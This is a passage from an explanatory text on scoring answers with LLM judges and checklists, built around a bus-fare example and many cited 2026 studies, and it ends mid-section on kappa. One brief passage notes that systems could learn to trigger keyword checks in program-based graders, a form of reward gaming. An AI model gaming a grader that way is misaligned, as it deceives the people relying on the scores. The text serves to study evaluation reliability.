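Some benchmarks grade the use of images separately from the use of text. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, have 140 tasks in which a system receives a question with images, searches the web and writes a report with citations. The score has three components, called FLAE, TRACE and MOSAIC:

| Component | Weight | What it checks |
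|---|---|---|
| FLAE | 20% | Quality of the writing and analysis |
| TRACE | 50% | Whether cited web pages support the claims (30%) and whether the report gets the supplied images right (20%) |
| MOSAIC | 30% | Whether statements match the images included in the report |

The judge checks the report against a written description of the supplied images, without seeing the images themselves. The person who writes the task also writes this description, which covers the key facts in the images, such as labels, numbers and trends. The judge gives a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 or more passes.

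The full method agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73.5% of pairs of reports, compared with 61.2% for a simple judging prompt. Without the check on supplied images, agreement fell to 68.0%. The human annotators agreed with one another 69.8% of the time. Only the overall figures from that study survive, so nobody can recheck them. In a later pilot, where people could also declare a tie, the method matched the human verdict on only 40% of pairs, but the pilot had just 20 pairs, too few to be conclusive.

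The image check is also unstable. When the same judge graded the same Gemini reports repeatedly, pairs of its verdicts agreed 73.3% of the time. On another set of reports, changing the judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.2 lowered the pass rate from 39% to 26%. This is probably partly because the judge gives a single verdict on a whole set of facts, so a small change in the score can move a report across the pass mark. Using a separate item for each fact might give more consistent results.

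Four systems that received no images still passed this check on 14% to 19% of tasks, possibly because the judge doesn't penalize missing details if the report doesn't misidentify anything. A report with little information about the images could then pass, so a checklist also needs items that require specific chart facts.

### When a table and a text disagree

Sometimes an answer must report a conflict between a table and the text. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a collection of inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers, gives the example of a model's performance listed as 69.74% in a table but 65.47% in the text. An answer that repeated either figure would satisfy the item "Discusses the model's performance". To satisfy "Says that the table gives 69.74% but the text gives 65.47%", it would have to point out the disagreement.

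A checklist item that only requires mentioning a flawed figure or table is much easier to pass than one that requires identifying the flaw. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed 31 papers, each with a known conflict between the text and a figure or table. The models weren't told about the conflicts. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but the graders judged that only 3.3% identified what was wrong with it. An item that required only a mention would have passed about 18 times as many reviews.

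Even 3.3% may be too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample and reached a decision on 19 accepted reviews, but both confirmed only 10. Many near misses criticized something else, so the item has to specify which two things conflict.

A question can also reveal too much by naming the figure to check. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues named the figure without saying that anything was wrong with it, and the share of accepted reviews rose from 4.3% to 20.4%. Telling the models to check for contradictions without naming the figure did not produce a similar rise. A question meant to test whether a system can find a conflict should therefore not point to the table.

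Suppose the text of the council report said that ridership rose by 40,000 between December and June, but a table in the report showed a rise of 30,000. One item could be "Says that the report's text gives a rise of 40,000 but its table gives 30,000". A second could require the answer to prefer the table's figure, because the chart also shows a rise of 30,000. Without the chart, the sources would not settle which figure was right, as with the seven bonuses in the legal study's report and the six in its schedule. The second item should then accept an answer that leaves the question open. If the text said "about 30,000" and the table showed 29,800, there would be no conflict to report, because the text's figure is rounded.

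## What the judge is shown

Suppose the letter in the bus-fare question says that the rail line closed on 1 April and will reopen in September. An answer that meets all five positive items and avoids the penalty scores 10 out of 10, even if it also says that the letter calls the closure permanent. That error would mislead anyone planning next year's buses.

The judge can't detect this error without seeing the letter, because the answer reads well on its own. But seeing the letter isn't enough, since none of the six items covers the reopening. A judge that detected the mistake could record it only by wrongly failing an item that the answer meets. The builder would need to add another penalty item, such as "Misreports what a source says". The table assumes that the checklist has one.

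| What the judge sees besides the answer and checklist | Can it catch the misquotation? | What else could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | It has to guess on any item that doesn't state the expected fact |
| The question | No | It marks by its own idea of the answer |
| The reference answer | No, because the reference doesn't mention the reopening | It fails a correct point that the reference leaves out |
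| All the sources | Yes | It misreads a source or overlooks the relevant line |
| Selected extracts | Only if they include the sentence about September | It treats a true statement as unsupported because the evidence is missing |

### Marking from the items alone

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion to CL-bench from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, shows the judge the least. Its judge, GPT-5.1, sees only the answer and the yes-or-no items. The benchmark has 5,348 of these items across 405 tasks about everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs.

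Each item therefore has to contain everything the judge needs. One item gives the exact amount of gold each of ten players had five minutes into a game, so the judge can check the answer's figures without the game's log.

The builders left out the task and its material because including them tended to make the judge follow its marking instructions less reliably. They also thought it might make the verdicts more subjective. They report this as an observation, without figures, but it is plausible. The material averages 19,400 tokens and can exceed 170,000, and a judge shown the whole task may start solving it instead of marking the answer.

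The builders checked the judge's verdicts on 100 answers by hand and found that more than 90% were right. This suggests that a judge can usually tell whether an answer contains what a self-contained item describes. The check doesn't show whether the judge catches errors that no item covers. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find the largest recurring drain on someone's money from four months of bank statements. It correctly named convenience stores, but got the monthly totals wrong and added unsupported speculation. A judge that isn't shown the statements can check the totals against an item that lists them, but it can't tell that the speculation is unsupported unless an item identifies it as such.

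### What the sources add

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much a judge misses without the sources. On seven public datasets, they kept the judge the same and varied only what they showed it.

In one example, a user asked what it typically costs to build a second story onto a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

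The clearest overall result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flagged and the share of supported claims it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

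A more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but without the document the three judges' scores differed by at most 0.022. Stronger models have been released since, but even they can't determine the contents of a letter about an invented city without reading it.

A judge given the source may still not use it well. On summaries of long documents, adding the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, so the benefit may be smaller for multi-passage questions with very long sources.

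These judges were looking for errors in a text rather than marking a checklist, so the gain from 0.58 to 0.78 won't carry over directly. If an item reads "Says that the rail line closed on 1 April", the judge already has the fact, and seeing the letter should add little. The results are more relevant to open-ended items such as "Misreports what a source says", where the judge has to find the error itself.

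The authors all work at a company, Hosho. Of the 81 numerical predictions they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the threshold they had set in advance. These failures are a good reason to doubt the theory behind the predictions, but they matter less for the comparison on 1,100 claims, which the authors scored directly against existing human labels.

Showing the judge the sources also doesn't make up for a badly written checklist. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the source, one response and ten general items about faithfulness to the source. A response had to meet all ten to pass. Only 41% of the responses that human annotators considered faithful passed, compared with 81% when the judge gave a single overall verdict without a checklist.

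The checklist passed an even smaller share of the faithful answers to questions about retrieved passages, only 34%. One item prohibited any conclusion, inference or generalization that went beyond what the source directly supported, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers, depending on the run. Another, which prohibited merging passages, failed 15 to 17. On the bus-fare checklist, items like these could penalize the inference that earns 3 points. "Misreports what a source says" is safer because it allows conclusions that the source doesn't state.

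A few general checklist items may be enough. With the first three of the ten, the judge passed 78% of the faithful responses and caught 93% of the unfaithful ones. With all ten, it caught 95% of the unfaithful ones.

### Choosing extracts

Sending long sources with every answer is expensive, so a builder might show the judge only the relevant parts. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 166 answers written from retrieved passages. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three source sentences closest in meaning. These extracts made up 11% of the source.

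The judge found 92.7% of the marked errors with the whole source and 90.8% with the extracts, keeping 98% of its recall. But false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the standard set in advance.

The selection was based on the claims in each answer. For the misquoted letter, a search based on the claim about a permanent closure should find the sentence about September. If a builder chose extracts only once, using the checklist, they would probably keep only the closure date, and the judge could not catch the misquotation. The builder therefore has to choose extracts separately for each answer.

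Adding irrelevant documents did much less harm than replacing the right source with the wrong one. Mixing the right source with 2, 5 or 10 unrelated documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Showing the source for a different question instead led to 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when no source was shown. Most multi-passage questions come with only a few sources, so showing all of them is usually simpler and safer than selecting extracts.

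Asking the judge for evidence also helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by only half a point. For the bus-fare answer, the judge would have to cite the sentence about September before applying the penalty.

Showing the judge the question was less useful. In a separate test on short factual answers, a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to think of its own answer and grade against that. The prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole gap. A judge needs the question only for checklist items that refer to it, such as "Answers the question asked".

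### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise have to work out the right answer itself. According to *No Free Labels* (2025), judges without a correct reference agree well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves, and an expert-written reference largely fixes this. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, generally bringing them closer to human judgments.

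A judge can also write its own reference answer before marking. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found that this tied a model's ability to judge answers more closely to its ability to produce them. Writing a reference doesn't help when the judge gets the question wrong, because it then marks against its own mistake.

Even a good reference leaves some marking decisions open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each had the question, the official grading rules and the model answer. The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions. On the third, some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules didn't cover this case. Two examiners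 gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored them in or near the higher range. A checklist can settle such a case in advance by giving the citation its own item and weight.

Kumar and colleagues compared showing the judge a reference answer with showing it the supporting text. On questions with a single correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Some of the reference's advantage was automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

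Showing the judge a reference made it worse at grading news summaries. The reference was a person's summary of the article, and the judge looked for errors in other summaries of the same article. Precision in the table is the share of the judge's reported errors that were real.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
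| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the whole article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. With both, the judge flagged more than twice as many correct sentences as it did with the article alone.

Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a reference is only one of many good summaries. A sentence can be true to the article but missing from the reference, and a judge that relies on the reference will mark it unsupported. They also suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, though they didn't test this. The news result comes from one dataset and one judge, but two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores.

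A bus-fare answer has both kinds of content. The closure date and the chart values each have one correct answer, so the judge can check them against a reference. The explanation is more like a summary. If an answer adds that some of the rise could be seasonal, a judge relying on the reference might object because the reference doesn't mention it. The builder can avoid this by putting the facts that have one correct answer into the checklist items and not showing the judge the rest of the reference.

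### When the reference is incomplete

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show that incomplete references mostly make judges too strict. They had a judge mark 624 short factual answers as correct or incorrect using only a list of accepted answers. The judge wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the 66 were missing from the list.

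A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that a short answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues built a grader that generally trusts a match and otherwise consults facts retrieved from Wikipedia. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that used only the references. (This gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight.)

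Adding retrieved facts didn't always help. On answers that the dataset's own reference-based labels already accepted, the judge's error was 0.192 with only the references and 0.244 with the facts added. Retrieved facts can be loosely worded or wrong, so they can also lead the judge to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

For a multi-passage question, the supplied sources could replace Wikipedia. If an answer's explanation differed from the reference, the judge would check the sources before failing it. But this would only correct grading that is too strict. The answer that misquotes the letter matches the reference on everything the reference covers, so a judge that accepted matching answers without checking the sources would still give it full marks.

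An incomplete document can also cause a judge to miss errors it would otherwise have caught. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave judges answers that cited an internet standard that a newer one had already replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some runs, they also received a record that omitted the replacement and listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 such errors each judge caught.

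| Judge | With the texts alone | With the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges also caught fewer errors when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. When the researchers labeled the record an unverified note or warned that it might have gaps, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching, but some false alarms also returned.

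The incomplete record led judges to miss errors, and the reference summary led them to report errors that weren't there. In both cases, the judges seem to have relied on a short, convenient document even though they had better evidence. A builder who shows a judge the reference should probably tell the judge that it is one acceptable answer and may leave things out. Shah and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but the warning they tested was about a record, not a reference answer.

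### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge may also ignore the reference because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on short questions from four datasets. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked the judges to mark answers against it. For example, they changed a reference from the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows the new reference should pass an answer naming Joyce John II and fail one naming Buffon.

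Many judges didn't follow the swapped reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The main error was rejecting answers that matched the reference provided. When Lee and colleagues chose a reference that matched the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly fell, so the judges evidently could do the task.

Lee and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their conclusion that more capable models don't fix the problem. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points. On the science questions, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. Asking an older model to reason isn't a reliable fix, though. When GPT-4o had to explain its thinking step by step, its loss on those questions grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

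The bus-fare question avoids this problem because no judge has prior information about an invented city's buses. The risk is greater in tests that alter a well-known fact. If the test's builders change the date of a famous treaty in both the source and the reference, the judge may fail an answer that gives the altered date and pass one that gives the real date from memory.

If the reference contains a mistake, a judge that ignores it and relies on its own knowledge may give the right mark. But the builder won't know which standard the judge used, and won't be able to tell from the score that the reference needs correcting.

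### Marking in two passes

These results suggest using the judge twice. In the first pass, it marks the self-contained items while seeing only the answer, as in CL-bench Life. In the second, it gets the sources and one or two penalty items for misreporting them, and must cite the source sentence that the answer contradicts. If the penalty is 2 points, the answer that calls the rail closure permanent gets 10 points in the first pass and drops to 8 in the second.

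The judge doesn't need the full reference answer in either pass, because the items state what the builder requires. None of these studies compared this arrangement with a single judge that sees everything, so a builder should try both on answers that people have already marked. The trial set should include some correct answers that add points missing from the reference, and some answers that misreport a source on a point that no other item covers.

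## Adding item marks into a score

A judge can mark the six bus-fare items in six separate requests or all in one. It can mark each item as met or not met, or also use marks in between. Both choices can change the marks that a program then adds up.

### One item per request or all at once

Marking items separately takes more work, because the judge must reread the answer for each item. But it guards against what *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls the halo effect, in which a good impression from one item carries over to the next. Psychologists described this effect in human raters a century ago.

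*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how marks change when items share a request, an effect it calls interference. The same judge marked the same medical answers both with one item per request and with up to ten. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 88.7% of the individual marks stayed the same, but the full set of marks stayed the same for only 36% of the answers. Repeated runs with different random seeds agreed on at least 98% of marks, so the changes came mainly from the other items in the request.

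The gap between 88.7% and 36% arises mostly because each additional item gives an answer another chance to have a mark change. In a run with eight items, 88.4% of the marks stayed the same. If marks changed independently, all eight would stay the same for 0.884⁸, or 37%, of answers, and the actual figure was 35%. Order also affects the marks. When Qwen3-14B judged ResearchQA answers on a scale from 0 to 4, it gave every item the same mark after a reshuffle for only 26% of answers.

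Marking items together instead of separately can raise or lower a judge's agreement with GPT-4.1. On the medical answers, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's marks 83.0% of the time when it marked items separately and 81.5% when it marked them together. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it marked them together, at 77.3% against 72.9%. In the paper, training judges to give the same marks either way made them more consistent but only sometimes brought them closer to GPT-4.1.

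*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared marking items separately with marking them together, using human marks to measure accuracy. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, putting several items in one request changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes for the better. On records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a request held four or five items, often by ten points or more. A bus-fare answer is far shorter than either, so marking all six items together would probably lower accuracy only a little, on average.

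Average accuracy can stay about the same even when many individual decisions change. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied requests that contain several people's texts instead of several checklist items. When they regrouped the same 2,000 texts into different batches of 25, small open models changed 11% to 22% of their decisions on two tasks, one of which was grading short answers. Overall accuracy was still close to that of marking each text alone. This is acceptable for comparing two systems over hundreds of questions, but separate requests are safer when one answer's score matters.

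### Two levels or three

An answer that quotes the December and June ridership but not the March ridership partly meets the bus-fare chart item. If the only levels are "satisfied" and "not satisfied", the answer gets no points for that item. If there is a third level, "partly satisfied", it gets half the points.

*ResearchRubrics* tested how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its nine human markers, using both two-level marking and three-level marking, which allows partial credit. F1, averaged over the possible verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative.

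Part of that 20-point drop occurs because chance agreement is less likely with three levels than with two. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Gemini's best results, 0.760 and 0.567, would then be 52% and 35% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, so three levels still look worse, but by less. The researchers got the judges' two-level marks by counting "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". The experiment therefore shows that judges and people disagree about what counts as partial, but it doesn't show whether a judge does better when asked a yes-or-no question. Choosing two or three levels didn't change the ranking of the three research systems, although each scored 6 to 8 points higher with partial credit.

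Longer scales have mixed results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false marks with marks from 0 to 10. The longer scale made verdicts more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but it lowered accuracy in all four settings with the stronger judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge rate chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no item about factual accuracy. On four items with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time but was usually within one level.

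Scales help separate answers when the criteria are broad. In a test on 94 pairs of arguments, *ExecRubrics* had Qwen3-14B mark qualities such as clarity and credibility. The better argument scored higher in 65% of pairs with yes-or-no marks and in 90% with marks from 1 to 10. Part of the gap comes from ties, which counted as failures. Yes-or-no marks produced 17 ties, and the scale produced one. Bus-fare items name specific facts and conclusions, so yes-or-no marks suit them better.

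### The weighted sum

Most of the checklists described so far use some version of this formula:

**Score** = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

An item's mark is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Penalty items have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the numerator but doesn't change the denominator. Rao and Callison-Burch then limit the result to between 0 and 1.

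Suppose Answer C reports the council's claim, the three chart values and the rail closure, and stops there. It meets only the first three items:

(1 + 2 + 1) / 10 = **0.40**

Answer B, from the first example, meets all five positive items but also says that free fares had no effect:

(1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 3 − 2) / 10 = **0.80**

The lower limit gives any answer that would score below 0 the same score as a blank page. For example, an answer that says only that free fares had no effect scores 0 instead of −0.20. The formula in *ResearchRubrics* has no such limit, so a very bad answer there can lower a system's average more than a missing one.

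Builders also need a rule for items that the judge can't decide. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets the judge mark an item "cannot assess", and in their main experiments they dropped such items from both the numerator and the denominator. That can be generous, since A's score would rise from 8/10 to 8/8 if the judge marked the chart item "cannot assess" because Answer A quotes no figures. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, a task can't pass if any item is ambiguous.

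Some checklists turn penalties into positive items that an answer meets by avoiding an error. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional spreadsheets, has 140 of these among its 791 items, and a blank response meets all 140. If the bus-fare penalty became "Does not say that free fares had no effect", worth 2 points, a blank response would score 2/12, or 0.17. *GDP.xlsx* avoids rewarding blank responses by requiring a response to meet every item, including at least one that calls for actual content.

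### All-or-nothing scoring, required items and groups

A weighted sum lets easy points make up for a missing hard one. Answer C scores 0.40 even though it doesn't address how much of the rise is due to free fares. Builders have three main ways to prevent this, apart from the staged marks in HiEviDR-Bench.

The strictest method is all-or-nothing scoring, which *ShellBench* and *GDP.xlsx* use. An answer passes only if it meets every positive item and avoids every penalty.

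A milder rule makes only some items mandatory. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognize problems in professional work, an answer that fails any mandatory item scores zero. An answer that meets them all starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.35 more for "good-to-have" items and 0.25 for "ideal" ones. *KWBench* justifies this rule on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate is harmful however well it is written up.

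The third way is to put related items into groups. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's positive items and triggers none of its penalties. The group's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its items' weights. Points earned in one group can still make up for points missed in another.

The bus-fare checklist could have one group for the three source items, worth 4 points, and another for the inference, the conclusion and the penalty, worth 8 points. The table compares the rules. It treats the inference and the conclusion as the required items and otherwise keeps the weighted sum.

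| Rule | Answer A: no figures | Answer B: overclaims | Answer C: facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Required items | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Groups | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Required items fix the problem with Answer C without affecting the other two answers. Grouping gives A and B different scores, but it gives B the same score as C, even though B contains the right inference and C contains none. A builder who thinks B's overclaim is that serious may want this result. Otherwise, the penalty should stay outside the group.

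Groups may not need to require every item for credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained medical models against different scoring rules and found that giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring every item.

### What all-or-nothing scoring costs

All-or-nothing scoring is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly passes a met item 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A perfect answer to a checklist with *n* items then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ. For the six bus-fare items, that is 74%. For 16 items, it is:

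0.95¹⁶ = **0.44**

Suppose an answer passes only if the judge marks every item on a checklist of about 15 as met, and the judge is right 95% of the time on each item, with independent errors. More than half of perfect answers would fail. To pass 90% of them, the judge would have to be right 99.3% of the time on each item. Under a weighted sum without penalties, the 95% judge would give perfect answers an average score of 0.95 out of 1.

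The 44% figure holds only if errors on different items are independent. Every row of the next table has the same error rate of 5% per item, but the errors are distributed differently in each row.

| How the errors fall | Perfect answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same answer | 20% |
| Independently | 44% |
| Only in half of the answers, at 10% per item | 59% |
| On all 16 items at once, in 5% of the answers | 95% |

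Errors that cluster in the same answers therefore do less damage. Some clustering seems likely, because a judge that struggles with an answer's unusual wording may fail it on several items. But Asgari and colleagues found little sign of clustering in security reports with planted flaws. For each task, they multiplied the pass rates of the separate items, and the product was within 2 percentage points of the share of correct reports that passed. This was a fairly easy test, because several of their checklists passed nearly all the correct reports or almost none, which would make clustering hard to detect.

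A pass under all-or-nothing scoring is strong evidence that an answer meets every item. If the judge also wrongly passes 5% of unmet items, an answer that misses one of the 16 items passes only about 2% of the time, while a perfect answer is 19 times as likely to pass. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore reasonable for choosing answers to use without checking, but it's a poor estimate of how many answers are good. CL-bench's solve rates follow the same rule, so even modest judging errors could lower them considerably.

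Allowing one failed item raises the share of perfect answers that pass from 44% to 81% in the 16-item example. When Asgari and colleagues made this change to a set of model-written checklists, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording had made no difference. The allowance shouldn't cover required items, though. If it did, an answer could pass the bus-fare checklist without saying whether the council is right.

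### Why weights are value judgements

The weights reflect what the builder wants from an answer. Nothing in the three bus-fare sources makes the conclusion worth three times as much as reporting the closure. A city accountant might care most about the figures, while a journalist might worry more about the claim that free fares had no effect.

These preferences decide which of the tied answers wins, and a defensible change in points could favor either one. If the chart item were worth 3 points instead of 2, Answer B would lead by 0.82 to 0.73. If the penalty were 3 points instead, Answer A would lead by 0.80 to 0.70.

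Giving every item the same weight is also a choice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, while the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher.

Weights usually matter less when a test averages many questions. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, bases its weights on professional judgement. It tripled the weight of one category of items at a time, and the only change in the ranking was that the third and fourth models sometimes swapped places. This suggests that the ranking depends little on the exact weights, but it is weak evidence about how much they affect the score of any single answer.

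### When the checklist doesn't pick a winner

Some checklists have no weights and leave the judge to choose the better answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. One reply gives two options and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria the first reply meets have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes the second reply win, and the checklist permits either weighting. Reading more carefully wouldn't help the judge choose, because the missing information is about what the user values.

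Pan and colleagues tested whether judges notice when each of two answers is better on a different criterion. They built 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as unit conversion, with marks on five yes-or-no criteria. In 1,345 conflicting pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion. The judges received the correct marks and were told to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Six open models, running without extended reasoning, got every clear case right but still picked winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicting pairs. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer was better on more criteria, although the models had been told not to decide by majority.

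Models that reason first almost never broke the rule when they were given the item marks. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, with no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. Choosing isn't wrong in itself, since nobody had told the model to abstain, but in 119 of those cases it didn't say what trade-off it had made. A user would then have no way to know that the verdict depended on the model's own priorities.

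Numerical weights let a program pick a winner where there would otherwise be no verdict, but it will do so even if the builder chose the weights casually. Pan and colleagues suggest stating a range of acceptable weights and naming a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting in the range. Suppose the builder of the bus-fare checklist would accept anything from 1 to 3 points for each of the chart item and the penalty. There is then no clear winner between Answers A and B. Answer B beats Answer C throughout the range, because the inference and the conclusion add 6 points and the penalty takes away at most 3.

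Someone has to choose the range of weights, and narrowing it to decide more comparisons can make the added decisions less consistent with people's judgments. Pan and colleagues applied the method to 30,425 comparisons of chatbots in which people had marked four qualities and named an overall winner. Without any weights, the rule that a winner must be worse on none of the qualities decided 78.0% of comparisons. Limiting each quality's weight to between 20% and 40% raised this to 80.5%. Excluding comparisons that the person called a tie, the rule's choice contradicted the person's in 0.9% of the original decisions and 3.9% of the new ones.

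### Writing the scoring rule as a program

*ExecRubrics* avoids the limits of a flat weighted sum by having a language model turn the criteria into a Python program, which can include conditions, alternatives and penalties that override other points. The model writes the program once for a whole test, and the program then scores each answer without a judge.

The researchers tried nine versions, using three models to write the programs and three levels of access to text-analysis tools. They measured how often each program gave the better of two answers the higher score. They compared the results with those from Qwen3-30B marking the same criteria in plain language, and from GPT-5.5 choosing the better answer directly.

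| Test | Pairs | Qwen3-30B with criteria | Best program | GPT-5.5 choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 255 | 52% | 53% | 64% |
| ArgQuality | 94 | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| HelpSteer | 300 | 62% | 75% | 79% |

The fastest set of programs ran 192 times as fast as the Qwen judge on average. The set with the 91% result was 13 times as fast.

These results are less impressive than they look. A different program was best on each test, and choosing the best of nine after seeing the scores overstates how well the method works. On HealthBench, 53% is barely better than chance. On ArgQuality, the programs beat a judge limited to yes-or-no marks, but the smaller Qwen3-14B scored 90% there when allowed to mark from 1 to 10.

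The programs also have the same weakness as matching words against an approved answer. A program that GPT-5.5 wrote to score arguments contains lists of phrases such as "because", "therefore" and "according to". An answer could use all three and still wrongly attribute the whole rise to free fares. *ExecRubrics* acknowledges that systems could learn to trigger such checks. It also reports a scoring bug in a function that declared a maximum of 20 points when its positive parts added up to only 19. The researchers didn't test whether people find the programs easier to understand than a checklist.

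For multi-passage questions, it seems better to leave the reading to a judge and use a program only to combine its marks. A bus-fare version needs just a few lines, with each name standing for a mark of 1 or 0:

```
points = 1*claim + 2*chart + 1*closure + 3*inference
if inference == 1:
    points = points + 3*conclusion
points = points - 2*no_effect
score = max(0, min(1, points / 10))
```

Under the condition in the second line, an answer that offers only a general caution about other causes gets no credit for the conclusion. Answers A, B and C keep their scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40. *ExecRubrics* didn't test this division of labor, but a builder can check such a short program by running it on all 64 combinations of the six marks and looking for scores that seem wrong.

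## How accurate and stable the grades are

A scoring program adds up the marks correctly but cannot detect a wrong one. If a judge passes Answer A on the inference item, running the same judge again shows whether it repeats the verdict, and running a different judge shows whether the two agree. A person can mark the item to check whether the verdict is right. Even if all of them agree, a total of 8 out of 10 may be too high for an answer that quotes no figures.

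A judge can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For example, it may make the same mistake every time, and other judges may make it too.

### Kappa

Raw agreement is the share of marks on which two markers match, and it can be high even when the judge is poor. The table shows invented marks from a person and a judge for 100 answers on two bus-fare items.

| | Inference item | Penalty item |
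|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 46 | 2 |
| Only the person says met | 4 | 4 |
| Only the judge says met | 4 | 4 |
| Both say not met | 46 | 90 |
| **Raw agreement** | **92%** | **92%** |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | **50%** | **88.7%** |
| **Kappa** | **0.84** | **0.29** |

The formula is:

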